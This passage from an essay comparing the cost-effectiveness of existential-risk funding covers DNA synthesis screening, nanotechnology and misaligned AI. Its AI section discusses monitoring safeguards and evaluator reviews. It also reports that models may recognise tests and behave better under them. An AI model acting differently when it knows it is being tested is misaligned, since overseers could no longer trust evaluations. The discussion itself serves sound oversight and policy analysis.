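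The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that companies in the main voluntary screening group hold about 80% of the world market, but IFP counts companies rather than sales. A few large firms can supply most of the DNA while many small ones sell it without checks, so the market may be further from IFP's target than NTI's estimate suggests.

### The law in late 2026

Screening was voluntary for most of its history. The largest recent change was a US national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has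 verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A 2024 policy had already tied federal funding to screening, but suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The new rule adds government testing, which should make it considerably stronger. Its main weakness is that it does not cover private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports an estimate that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. Someone planning an attack is more likely to be among the other customers. Suppliers may screen everyone rather than run two systems, but nothing requires them to.

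*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, collects American biosecurity experts' reactions to a new US policy regulating synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. The policy gives NIST a lot of work to do quickly but doesn't guarantee the funding.

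Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Bipartisan bills to do so are before both chambers, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the position elsewhere:

- The European Union is considering a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. They expect adoption in 2027.
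- Britain has published detailed guidance, which companies may ignore. IFP reports that the government now treats mandatory screening as a priority.
- New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but it has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.
- China and India have no national screening policy, although the largest Chinese companies say they screen to the industry's voluntary standard.

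China is the most important gap, since about a third of the providers of gene-length DNA are there. Foreign companies that want American customers have some reason to comply with American rules. According to IFP, one German provider bought better screening software because its customers depended on US research grants. Companies that sell only at home have no such incentive. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) adds that many providers in poorer countries face no requirement to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

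### Costs and benefits of mandatory screening

The direct costs of screening DNA orders are small. Free software can already compare sequences with lists of dangerous ones. Checking customers takes more work, but in a study cited by IFP, AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adds the cost of delayed or abandoned research and compares three policies over ten years. It estimates average net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from making screening a condition of EU research funding, much as the United States has done, and €4.6 billion from a law covering everyone. The law would return about €6 for every €1 spent, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion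 a year. An analysis for Britain found £3.50 of benefit per £1 spent, and Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect broadly similar results for the United States.

RAND ran its model 1,000 times with different values for more than 200 uncertain inputs, including the chance of a pandemic and the skill of attackers. Roughly half of the risk in the model comes from attacks and the rest from accidents. Screening would not affect half of the accident risk, because it comes from laboratories with permission to handle dangerous pathogens. The most uncertain inputs are still judgments about rare disasters, and Sentinel Bio helped fund the work. Even so, the estimated return is sixfold, so it could be considerably too high and the policy would still do more good than harm.

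These benefits are avoided deaths and economic losses from pandemics and attacks on agriculture. They provide little information about extinction risk, so a funder who cares about existential risk needs a separate estimate.

### A bottom-up estimate for screening

Governments spend heavily on biosecurity. The US federal government alone expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Very little such funding goes to DNA synthesis screening. IFP counts fewer than 50 people working on it full-time worldwide, and wants five times as many. Suppose a donor pays for 200 more people until 2030 to help governments write laws, test companies' screening and build cheap tools for checking customers.

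| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $160 million | Headcount sourced from IFP; $200,000 per person for each of four years assumed |
| Extinction risk from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1% or 0.01% | Sourced: biology experts or superforecasters in 2022 |
| Share of the risk that depends on commercial DNA | 25% | Assumed |
| Cut in that share if 80% of providers screen well | 40% | Assumed |
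| Share of the risk that falls while screening remains effective | 25% | Assumed: about 20 of the 74 years to 2100 |
| Chance that the donor's money makes the difference | 10% | Assumed |

With the experts' forecast, the expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.000025, or a quarter of a basis point, at a cost of $640 million per basis point. With the superforecasters' forecast, the cost is $64 billion per basis point.

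RAND's division of the risk suggests that screening can affect three-quarters of it. The table uses 25% because a pathogen capable of killing everyone seems more likely to come from a state weapons programme, which could make its own DNA. IFP writes that screening would deter or catch a substantial fraction of attackers, and the 40% is a guess at that fraction. If the three least certain inputs (25%, 40% and 10%) were each three times too high, the experts' price would rise to about $17 billion. Errors of the same size in the other direction would lower it to $24 million, but only if screening stopped every attack that depends on commercial DNA, which is implausible.

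The chance that the money makes a difference deserves the most attention, because governments are already acting. If the United States and the European Union would require universal screening by 2030 anyway, the donor might only bring effective worldwide coverage forward by two years. The benefit would then last two years instead of 20, and the cost would rise to $6.4 billion per basis point on the experts' forecast. Money may achieve more where progress is slower, such as in persuading Chinese companies and regulators, or in securing benchtop machines, a problem that IFP says nobody works on full-time.

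Screening still looks about 400 times as cost-effective as the $250 billion health programme on the same forecasts. Part of that gap arises because the health programme's price includes everything governments would spend, while the screening estimate leaves out the costs to companies and researchers. Leaving them out is reasonable if RAND is right that ordinary benefits exceed those costs several times over.

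### Protective equipment and early detection

Screening cannot stop every attack, and it does not help against a pathogen that has already escaped. In that case, good masks and respirators have an advantage over vaccines because they can block an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified. If essential workers can avoid infection, they can keep supplying food, water and electricity, which makes collapse less likely even if many people die.

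The price of a stockpile is easier to estimate than its effect. Suppose 50 million reusable respirators cost $30 each, or $1.5 billion before storage and replacement, and cut extinction risk from engineered pathogens by 5%. The stockpile would then cost $300 million per basis point of risk reduced on the biology experts' forecast and $30 billion on the superforecasters'. All three inputs are assumptions, and the 5% could easily be ten times too high, because workers must also receive the equipment in time, wear it properly and avoid infection at home. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest learning more cheaply by offering a bounty to people or companies that avoid catching flu for a year while continuing to provide essential services.

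Equipment works better with early warning. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner lets people respond when there are one thirty-second as many cases. Ordinary surveillance depends on patients falling ill and doctors testing them for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before many people have symptoms, which matters most for a disease with a long incubation period. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes early work on this approach in hospitals and wastewater, alongside a pandemic preparedness strategy backed by around £1 billion.

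Detection also has some value before an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues for better monitoring and the ability to trace an attack to its source, which could deter a government that expects to be found out. These measures would do less to deter a group that wants everyone to die, including its own members. Early warning is of little use to a country that cannot act on it, so a funder should not add separate estimates for detection and equipment as if each worked alone.

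### Agreements not to build mirror life

Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules with a particular handedness. Mirror life would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. No such organism exists, and building one is probably at least a decade away. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

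An agreement not to build mirror life could be unusually cheap. Few laboratories have the skills to build it, no industry depends on it, and research funders can refuse to pay for the critical steps. Research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may become medicines, could continue. NTI put mirror life on the agenda of its 2025 biosecurity meeting alongside DNA screening and AI.

The 2022 forecasts predate the warning, so they don't include a probability for this risk. If mirror life had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century, and a $10 million effort had a 5% chance of preventing it, the cost would be $20 million per basis point, far less than for screening. These numbers are invented, and the 5% may be too high because many relevant scientists already oppose the work. The remaining danger would come mainly from a government or group that ignores the agreement, and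 publicity could draw its attention to the idea.

### How AI has changed the problem since 2025

Weapons programmes used to need many trained biologists, and AI could reduce that need. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* collects AI companies' warnings from 2025. In April, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross its threshold for high biological risk soon, and in July it applied stricter safeguards to a new product as a precaution. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, one of OpenAI's models outscored 94% of expert virologists.

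Success on a written test does not show that a beginner can do the laboratory work. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The models did not substantially improve performance on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. But participants with access did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and AI has advanced considerably since then. IFP expects any later trial of this kind to find a larger effect.

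Lists of known dangerous sequences may miss new ones designed with AI, so CSIS recommends that companies also screen for what a sequence would do. AI tools that predict a protein's function can help with this screening. The new American rules require review at least every four years, which may be too slow for the technology they are meant to control.

AI could raise or lower the screening project's cost per basis point. If AI multiplied extinction risk by five, the factor biology experts gave for human-caused epidemics, the cost would fall from $640 million to $128 million per basis point on the experts' forecast. But if AI also made screening obsolete after five years instead of 20, the cost would be $512 million.

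Designing vaccines faster will not solve the problem quickly by itself, because companies still have to test and manufacture them, and billions of people have to receive them. Even with the fastest vaccine rollout in history, people in low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate protection against Covid-19. Until vaccines reach people faster, much of the value of DNA synthesis screening comes from delaying an attack while governments build stockpiles and detection systems.

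## Grey goo and advanced nanotechnology

Nobody has built the machines that would make nanotechnology an existential risk, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. A funder therefore has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that may be impossible. Biosecurity, by contrast, deals with techniques that already exist, such as altering pathogens.

### Drexler's replicator

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined microscopic machines, called assemblers, that would bond molecules together according to stored instructions. With the right instructions and supplies, an assembler could copy itself, making it a replicator. Drexler's example replicator contains a billion atoms and places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as bacteria reproduce in good conditions.

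If only the original machine built copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. But each copy also builds copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

number of replicators after t seconds = 2^(t ÷ 1,000)

If replicators doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, a single one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. If each contained a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg. Together, the replicators would weigh a ton after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

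In Drexler's example, the replicators float in a bottle of chemicals and would stop multiplying when the chemicals ran out. Grey goo would be far more dangerous because its replicators could use living things as raw material. Drexler feared that a laboratory accident might release replicators that would spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days.

### Distance, scarce materials and heat

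In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated physical limits on how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed replication, its descendants could convert the carbon in all living things into more replicators in about two hours.

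Grey goo replicators drifting at typical wind speeds would need about a month to cover the world from a single starting point. Someone who scattered them evenly at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack. Existing designs also call for far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.

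Waste heat is a stricter limit. If the replicators work too fast, they heat the planet until satellites notice or the living things they feed on burn. Freitas calculated the shortest time for the last doubling, when the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere:

time = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at the higher temperature − heat it receives from the Sun)

Freitas took the heat released to be about 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Dividing the heat by this rate gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. If the replicators heated the Earth to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. Chemistry that released a thousandth as much heat would shorten that doubling to about 1,000 seconds, but he knew of no design that could achieve this.

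Airborne replicators would leave much less time to respond. In theory, machines powered by sunlight could build copies of themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen in the air, and block out the Sun. Freitas estimated that existing instruments would detect them after almost two days, when they had reached 1% of the number needed to block sunlight completely. They would reach the full number 3.5 hours later. A monitor a million times more sensitive would add less than 11 hours of warning, because the population grows a millionfold in that time.

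Freitas thought people could still defeat an attack by launching defensive nanorobots from a million sites to drag fine nets through the atmosphere, sweeping all of it in about a day. But somebody would have to build this fleet before the attack, using technology as advanced as the attacker's. His conclusion that early detection makes an effective defence possible therefore depends on decades of preparation that nobody has begun.

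He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-roaming replicators, satellite surveillance for unexplained heat, and a long-term research programme on defences. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, argues against banning the whole field because a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences.

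### From accidents to cheap weapons

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that useful manufacturing required replicators. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed factories in which simple robot arms stay in fixed positions, as on an assembly line. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about their paper, an arm removed from such a factory would do nothing, and the factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer. It would also need purified materials, so it could not use a forest as raw material.

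If they are right, a company making ordinary products would never build anything close to grey goo, and an accident could not produce it. This answers Drexler's original fear, but Ray Kurzweil pointed out in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006) that it does not protect against somebody who builds grey goo on purpose.

Phoenix told the charity evaluator GiveWell that this would be hard (*A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014). The builder would have to shrink a factory, a computer and equipment for gathering and processing raw materials into a mobile machine too small to clean up easily. The machine would have no practical use, but Phoenix thought someone would probably try to build one eventually.

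Phoenix was more worried about ordinary weapons in enormous numbers. A factory that copied itself every day could become a billion factories in a month, which could make, for example, mosquito-like machines that inject poison. A country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive military advantage, so its rivals might attack before it could use the technology. He doubted that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons, because the available attacks and defences would change too quickly for anyone to predict the outcome of a war.

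Drexler similarly complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey also put nanotechnology weapons at the top of their list of extinction risks, above engineered pandemics. However, an arms race is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, and if it ended in nuclear war, a funder should not count that war under both nanotechnology and nuclear weapons.

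### Open Philanthropy's investigation

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, based its 2015 review mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. It called the review shallow and disclosed that the researcher who prepared it had once worked with Drexler.

The review found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

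The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was plausible, but they disagreed about its scope and how to develop it. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler wanted to begin with soft machines made from biological molecules such as DNA, and use them to build harder, more precise ones. The physicist Richard Jones thought it unclear how anyone would make that transition. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form of the technology might take only a decade with enough money and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three interviewees expected it to take longer.

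Open Philanthropy considered four ways to help:

- Meetings and studies could build agreement on feasibility, although similar efforts had run into difficulties.
- Policy research could examine arms control and economic effects, but might be premature until experts agreed that the technology was feasible.
- Research and development could steer the field. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand it.
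- Monitoring could tell funders when more work was needed.

Drexler knew of no technical safety agenda like the ones for AI, but he suggested designing factories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Phoenix suggested developing the technology openly, with hobbyists and academics, because gradual public progress would be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead. He had previously thought the opposite, which shows how hard it is to know which approach would reduce the risk.

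Very few people were working on this. The Foresight Institute, one of three nonprofits that the review listed, had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, and Phoenix estimated that total spending on the technology was around $1 million a year. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but Phoenix said very little nanotechnology funding was relevant.

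The field was neglected but not urgent, since Open Philanthropy judged that the technology posed no significant risk yet. The people it interviewed also thought that a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise a careful observer, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

A funder's case for waiting depends heavily on how plausible that exception is. Phoenix thought a secret programme might succeed in as little as ten years without anyone noticing, because the government could hire competent scientists who were not well known. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, adds that current weapons monitoring would not detect such work. Even so, the paper places the dangerous stage decades in the future and treats cyberattacks, biological attacks and advanced AI as more urgent.

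AI is the main reason to look at the question again. Since 2015, AI has made it much easier to predict protein structures and design new proteins, which should help with the soft machines that Drexler wanted to build first. AI could also help find the strong, conductive materials that Phoenix expected to be a bottleneck. But better protein design does not resolve Jones's doubt about moving from soft machines to hard ones, and laboratories still have to make and test whatever a computer designs. The spending figures are also more than a decade old, so a funder should update them before relying on them.

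### The disaster forecast for 2015

Some early forecasts were much more confident. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who soon afterwards helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to a mailing list for technological optimists that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival. His most realistic estimate was a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and AI capable of rapidly improving itself in 2020. He concluded that people had to build such AI sooner. In 2000 his institute predicted that its own system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

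The extinction forecast implied that somebody would have built devastating nanotechnology weapons by 2015. Nobody had, so the forecast clearly failed, although this does not show that the technology is impossible. The absence of a catastrophe is not by itself a fair test, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if humanity had gone extinct.

The error mattered because the forecast justified taking large risks with AI. Suppose building AI quickly has a 50% chance of killing everyone but otherwise removes the danger from nanotechnology, while building it slowly is safe. If nanotechnology has a 70% chance of killing everyone during the delay, hurrying raises humanity's chance of survival from 30% to 50%. If the nanotechnology risk is only 1%, hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 99% to 50%.

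Bostrom made a more cautious version of the argument in 2002. He thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make AI safer. The case for developing superintelligence quickly still depends on nanotechnology being a large and fairly near risk, though not on a disaster by 2015.

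### A low price with nothing to buy

Doubt about whether a technology is possible can go into an estimate as one more probability:

risk = chance it is possible × chance someone builds it this century if it is × chance of existential catastrophe if they do

With invented values of 30%, 20% and 1%, the risk is 0.06%, or 6 basis points. If the first value, the chance that the technology is possible, were 3% instead, the risk would be 0.6 basis points.

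A top-down estimate makes this look like an excellent opportunity. At Phoenix's figure of $1 million a year, the field spends $10 million in a decade. If doubling that would cut the risk by a tenth, the extra $10 million would remove 0.6 basis points, at about $17 million per basis point, compared with $640 million for DNA synthesis screening on the biology experts' forecast. Low spending also helped grey goo rank near the top of Recumbent's 2011 spreadsheet. Counting the whole National Nanotechnology Initiative would raise the cost to about $25 billion per basis point, but nearly all of that money funds unrelated work.

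A bottom-up estimate requires a specific project, and none of the candidates clearly reduces the risk. Suppose the $150 million research programme that Jones described would raise or lower the 6-basis-point risk by 5%, or 0.3 basis points. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk and a 40% chance that it raises it, the expected reduction is 0.06 basis points, at a cost of $2.5 billion per basis point. At even odds the expected reduction is zero, and at worse odds the programme increases the expected risk. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether faster progress would help, so it had no basis for choosing among these odds.

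### Paying for monitoring

Monitoring lets a funder postpone that choice until there is more to go on. Suppose a funder pays two part-time scientists $200,000 a year for 20 years, or $4 million in total, to publish an annual review of the technology. The funder also commits to spending $100 million on safety work if either of two things happens:

- An independent laboratory confirms that a programmable machine has assembled working parts for another such machine, molecule by molecule.
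- A government starts a programme to develop atomically precise manufacturing with a budget above $100 million a year.

The trigger for research has to come well before a factory can copy itself, because starting during a month of daily doubling would be too late. Phoenix expected a primitive factory without its own computer, roughly the kind described in the first condition, to appear before the dangerous stage.

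Suppose the technology has a 3% chance of reaching this point within 20 years, and that it would then carry a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. The safety programme would cut that risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. Monitoring would detect the development in two-thirds of cases and miss the rest because they are secret.

| Choice | Expected cost | Expected reduction | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
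| Start the safety programme now | $100 million | 0.3 basis points | $333 million |
| Monitor, and start it if the trigger is met | $6 million | 0.2 basis points | $30 million |
| Monitor, but never act | $4 million | None | No price |

The $6 million is the cost of monitoring plus a 2% chance of spending $100 million. The comparison is biased toward starting now, because it assumes that safety research done before anyone knows what the machines look like would be as useful as later research.

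Waiting gives up 0.1 basis points of risk reduction but saves an expected $94 million. Spending that money on DNA synthesis screening, at $640 million per basis point, would remove about 0.15 basis points, so waiting is better. Starting now would be better only if the funder's other options all cost more than $940 million per basis point.

These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of reaching the trigger were 0.3% instead of 3%, monitoring would cost $210 million per basis point. If another funder would have noticed and paid for the same safety work in half the cases, the original estimate of $30 million per basis point would double to $60 million. The funder also needs to set aside the $100 million, or agree with others on who will provide it, because the annual reviews reduce risk only if somebody acts on them.

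## Misaligned AI: safety research and governance

Funders can wait for warning signs in nanotechnology, but AI companies already release more capable systems every few months. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Donors can fund three kinds of work to reduce this risk: alignment research to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, evaluations and monitoring to detect systems that don't, and governance, meaning the laws and agreements that constrain developers. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so this work lowers the risk only if it changes what those companies do, or what governments make them do.

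### From a research grant to a safer system

A grant for alignment research pays for salaries and computing power, and it may produce a new method, such as a way to detect when a model gives deceptive answers. Several more things have to happen before the method lowers existential risk:

1. The method has to work on systems more capable than the ones researchers tested it on.
2. A leading company has to adopt it, even if it makes the product slower or more expensive.
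3. Other companies with similar systems have to adopt it too, because one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster.
4. The grant has to produce the method sooner than somebody else would have, and soon enough to matter.

Suppose $100 million of research has a 10% chance of producing a method that halves the risk from any developer who uses it. Suppose also that developers responsible for 40% of the risk would adopt it, and that there is a 25% chance nobody else would have found it in time. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5% of the risk. That costs $67 million per basis point on the AI experts' forecast and about $530 million on the superforecasters'. If the developers who adopt the method account for only 10% of the risk, both costs are four times as high.

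Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls his answer to careless competitors a "race to the top": a company that builds AI responsibly and still succeeds commercially raises the standard for the whole industry. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. His examples of costly safety decisions include strict biological safeguards and support for a California safety law, SB 53.

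Amodei was responding to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who had compiled a list of decisions that suggest the opposite. One was a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But the commitment would have mattered most when keeping it was expensive, so dropping it is some evidence against assuming that a company will adopt a costly method.

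Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach looks good to people who believe alignment is difficult but solvable with its current methods, and grim to people who believe those methods fall far short. A funder who holds the second view should replace the example's 10% chance of success with a much lower one, or support work that starts from different ideas.

### What the field spends

Grilo's count of about $114 million a year for AI safety dates from 2023. Companies' own safety spending is harder to count because the same staff and computers can serve both safety and product development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always put "a substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying, addressing and publicising AI risks and advocating regulation, but this description can't be converted into dollars.

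The table shows how much the count matters. It is based on Denkenberger and colleagues' mean assumption that doubling the work averts 3% of the bad scenarios, and on a separate assumption that returns are logarithmic over a decade of spending. Only the first row uses a published count.

| Yearly spending on AI safety | Marginal price per basis point, AI experts' 3% risk | Marginal price per basis point, superforecasters' 0.38% risk |
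|---|---|---|
| $114 million (Grilo, 2023) | $88 million | $690 million |
| $1 billion (assumed) | $770 million | $6.1 billion |
| $5 billion (assumed) | $3.9 billion | $30 billion |

As with government spending on nuclear risk, a donor should count AI companies' safety budgets as existing funding unless the grant pays for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as criticism of their own safety claims.

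Even generous safety budgets would be small compared with investment in more capable models. Calvin's list includes Anthropic deals for $500 billion of computing power, more than 4,000 times Grilo's figure for yearly spending across the whole safety field. Amodei calls such deals ordinary business.

### Evaluations, monitoring and METR's reviews

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, while monitoring checks for misbehaviour once the model is in use. Both could lower the risk by giving a company or government a reason to delay, restrict or repair a dangerous model.

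Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also describes safeguards in case that is wrong, including automated checks on what models do inside the company, restricted computing environments, and reviews of proposed code changes. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that these safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report also says models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour on a test less reassuring.

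Outside evaluators like METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, check such claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the AI agents these companies use internally.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. In May, METR (2026) had considered an earlier model and the danger of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low because the model seemed incapable of causing such harm, but found Anthropic's evidence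 inadequate.

A simple model shows why this matters to a funder:

risk = chance that models are capable of causing a catastrophe × chance that they would try × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose the first chance, that models are capable enough, is 1% and the second is 20%. If safeguards fail 5% of the time, the risk is 0.01%. If they fail 95% of the time, it is 0.19%. An evaluator could reasonably describe both as low. But if the first chance rises to 50%, the risk becomes 0.5% with the good safeguards and 9.5% with the bad ones. So a funder can learn very little from a low risk today about how much past spending on safeguards achieved, or how well those safeguards will work on later models.

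Evaluators may not have enough information to tell the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors move faster. This is sensible, since faster competitors could raise the risk, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning.

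Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If experts with extensive access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that depends on the threshold may take effect too late.

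Another problem is that tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. Suppose $100 million pays for a tenth of all useful evaluations, and that evaluations together reveal 30% of dangerous models in time. If companies respond well enough to prevent the disaster in 20% of those cases, the money removes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6% of the risk, at $56 million per basis point on the AI experts' forecast. If they do so in only 2% of cases, the cost rises to $560 million per basis point. Legal powers might solve this problem, though better tests would not. Amodei has proposed two that would help: embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and a government power to block dangerous models.

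### Buying time through governance

Companies have a reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued that the industry should slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

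A donor can pay people to draft laws, design ways to check compliance, or prepare international agreements. A limit on the speed of AI development works only if legislators pass it, an agency finds out what companies are doing internally, and foreign developers don't overtake the companies that comply. Even then, the delay lowers the risk only if people use the extra time well.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median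 of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting periods do more, because they slow the use of each new AI model in research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock use the same model of AI progress to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
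|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both sets of results depend on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes the ranges around the medians as wide. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario.

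The value of these delays depends on how much extra time would reduce the risk. Suppose another year of preparation would cut a 3% extinction risk by a tenth, or 30 basis points. If every day is equally useful, a delay of two and a half days would reduce the risk by about 0.2 basis points, and a delay of 126 days by about 10. If another year would halve the risk instead, the same delays would reduce it by about 1 and 52 basis points. Amodei's view is closer to the second case, because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

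Suppose a $20 million campaign has a 1% chance of getting every leading developer to observe a 60-day wait. The price is about $190 million per basis point if a year's wait would cut the risk by a tenth, and about $40 million if it would halve the risk. Both prices are about eight times as high under the superforecasters' forecast. As with DNA synthesis screening, others are already pushing for the policy, so the campaign could add much less than one percentage point to the chance of adoption.

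Lifland thinks even a 90-day wait is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much too short for the United States to slow down alone. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A donor who agrees with Lifland should put more money into diplomacy and verification, whereas one who agrees with Amodei can expect more from domestic law.

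### Jones's estimate for a whole country

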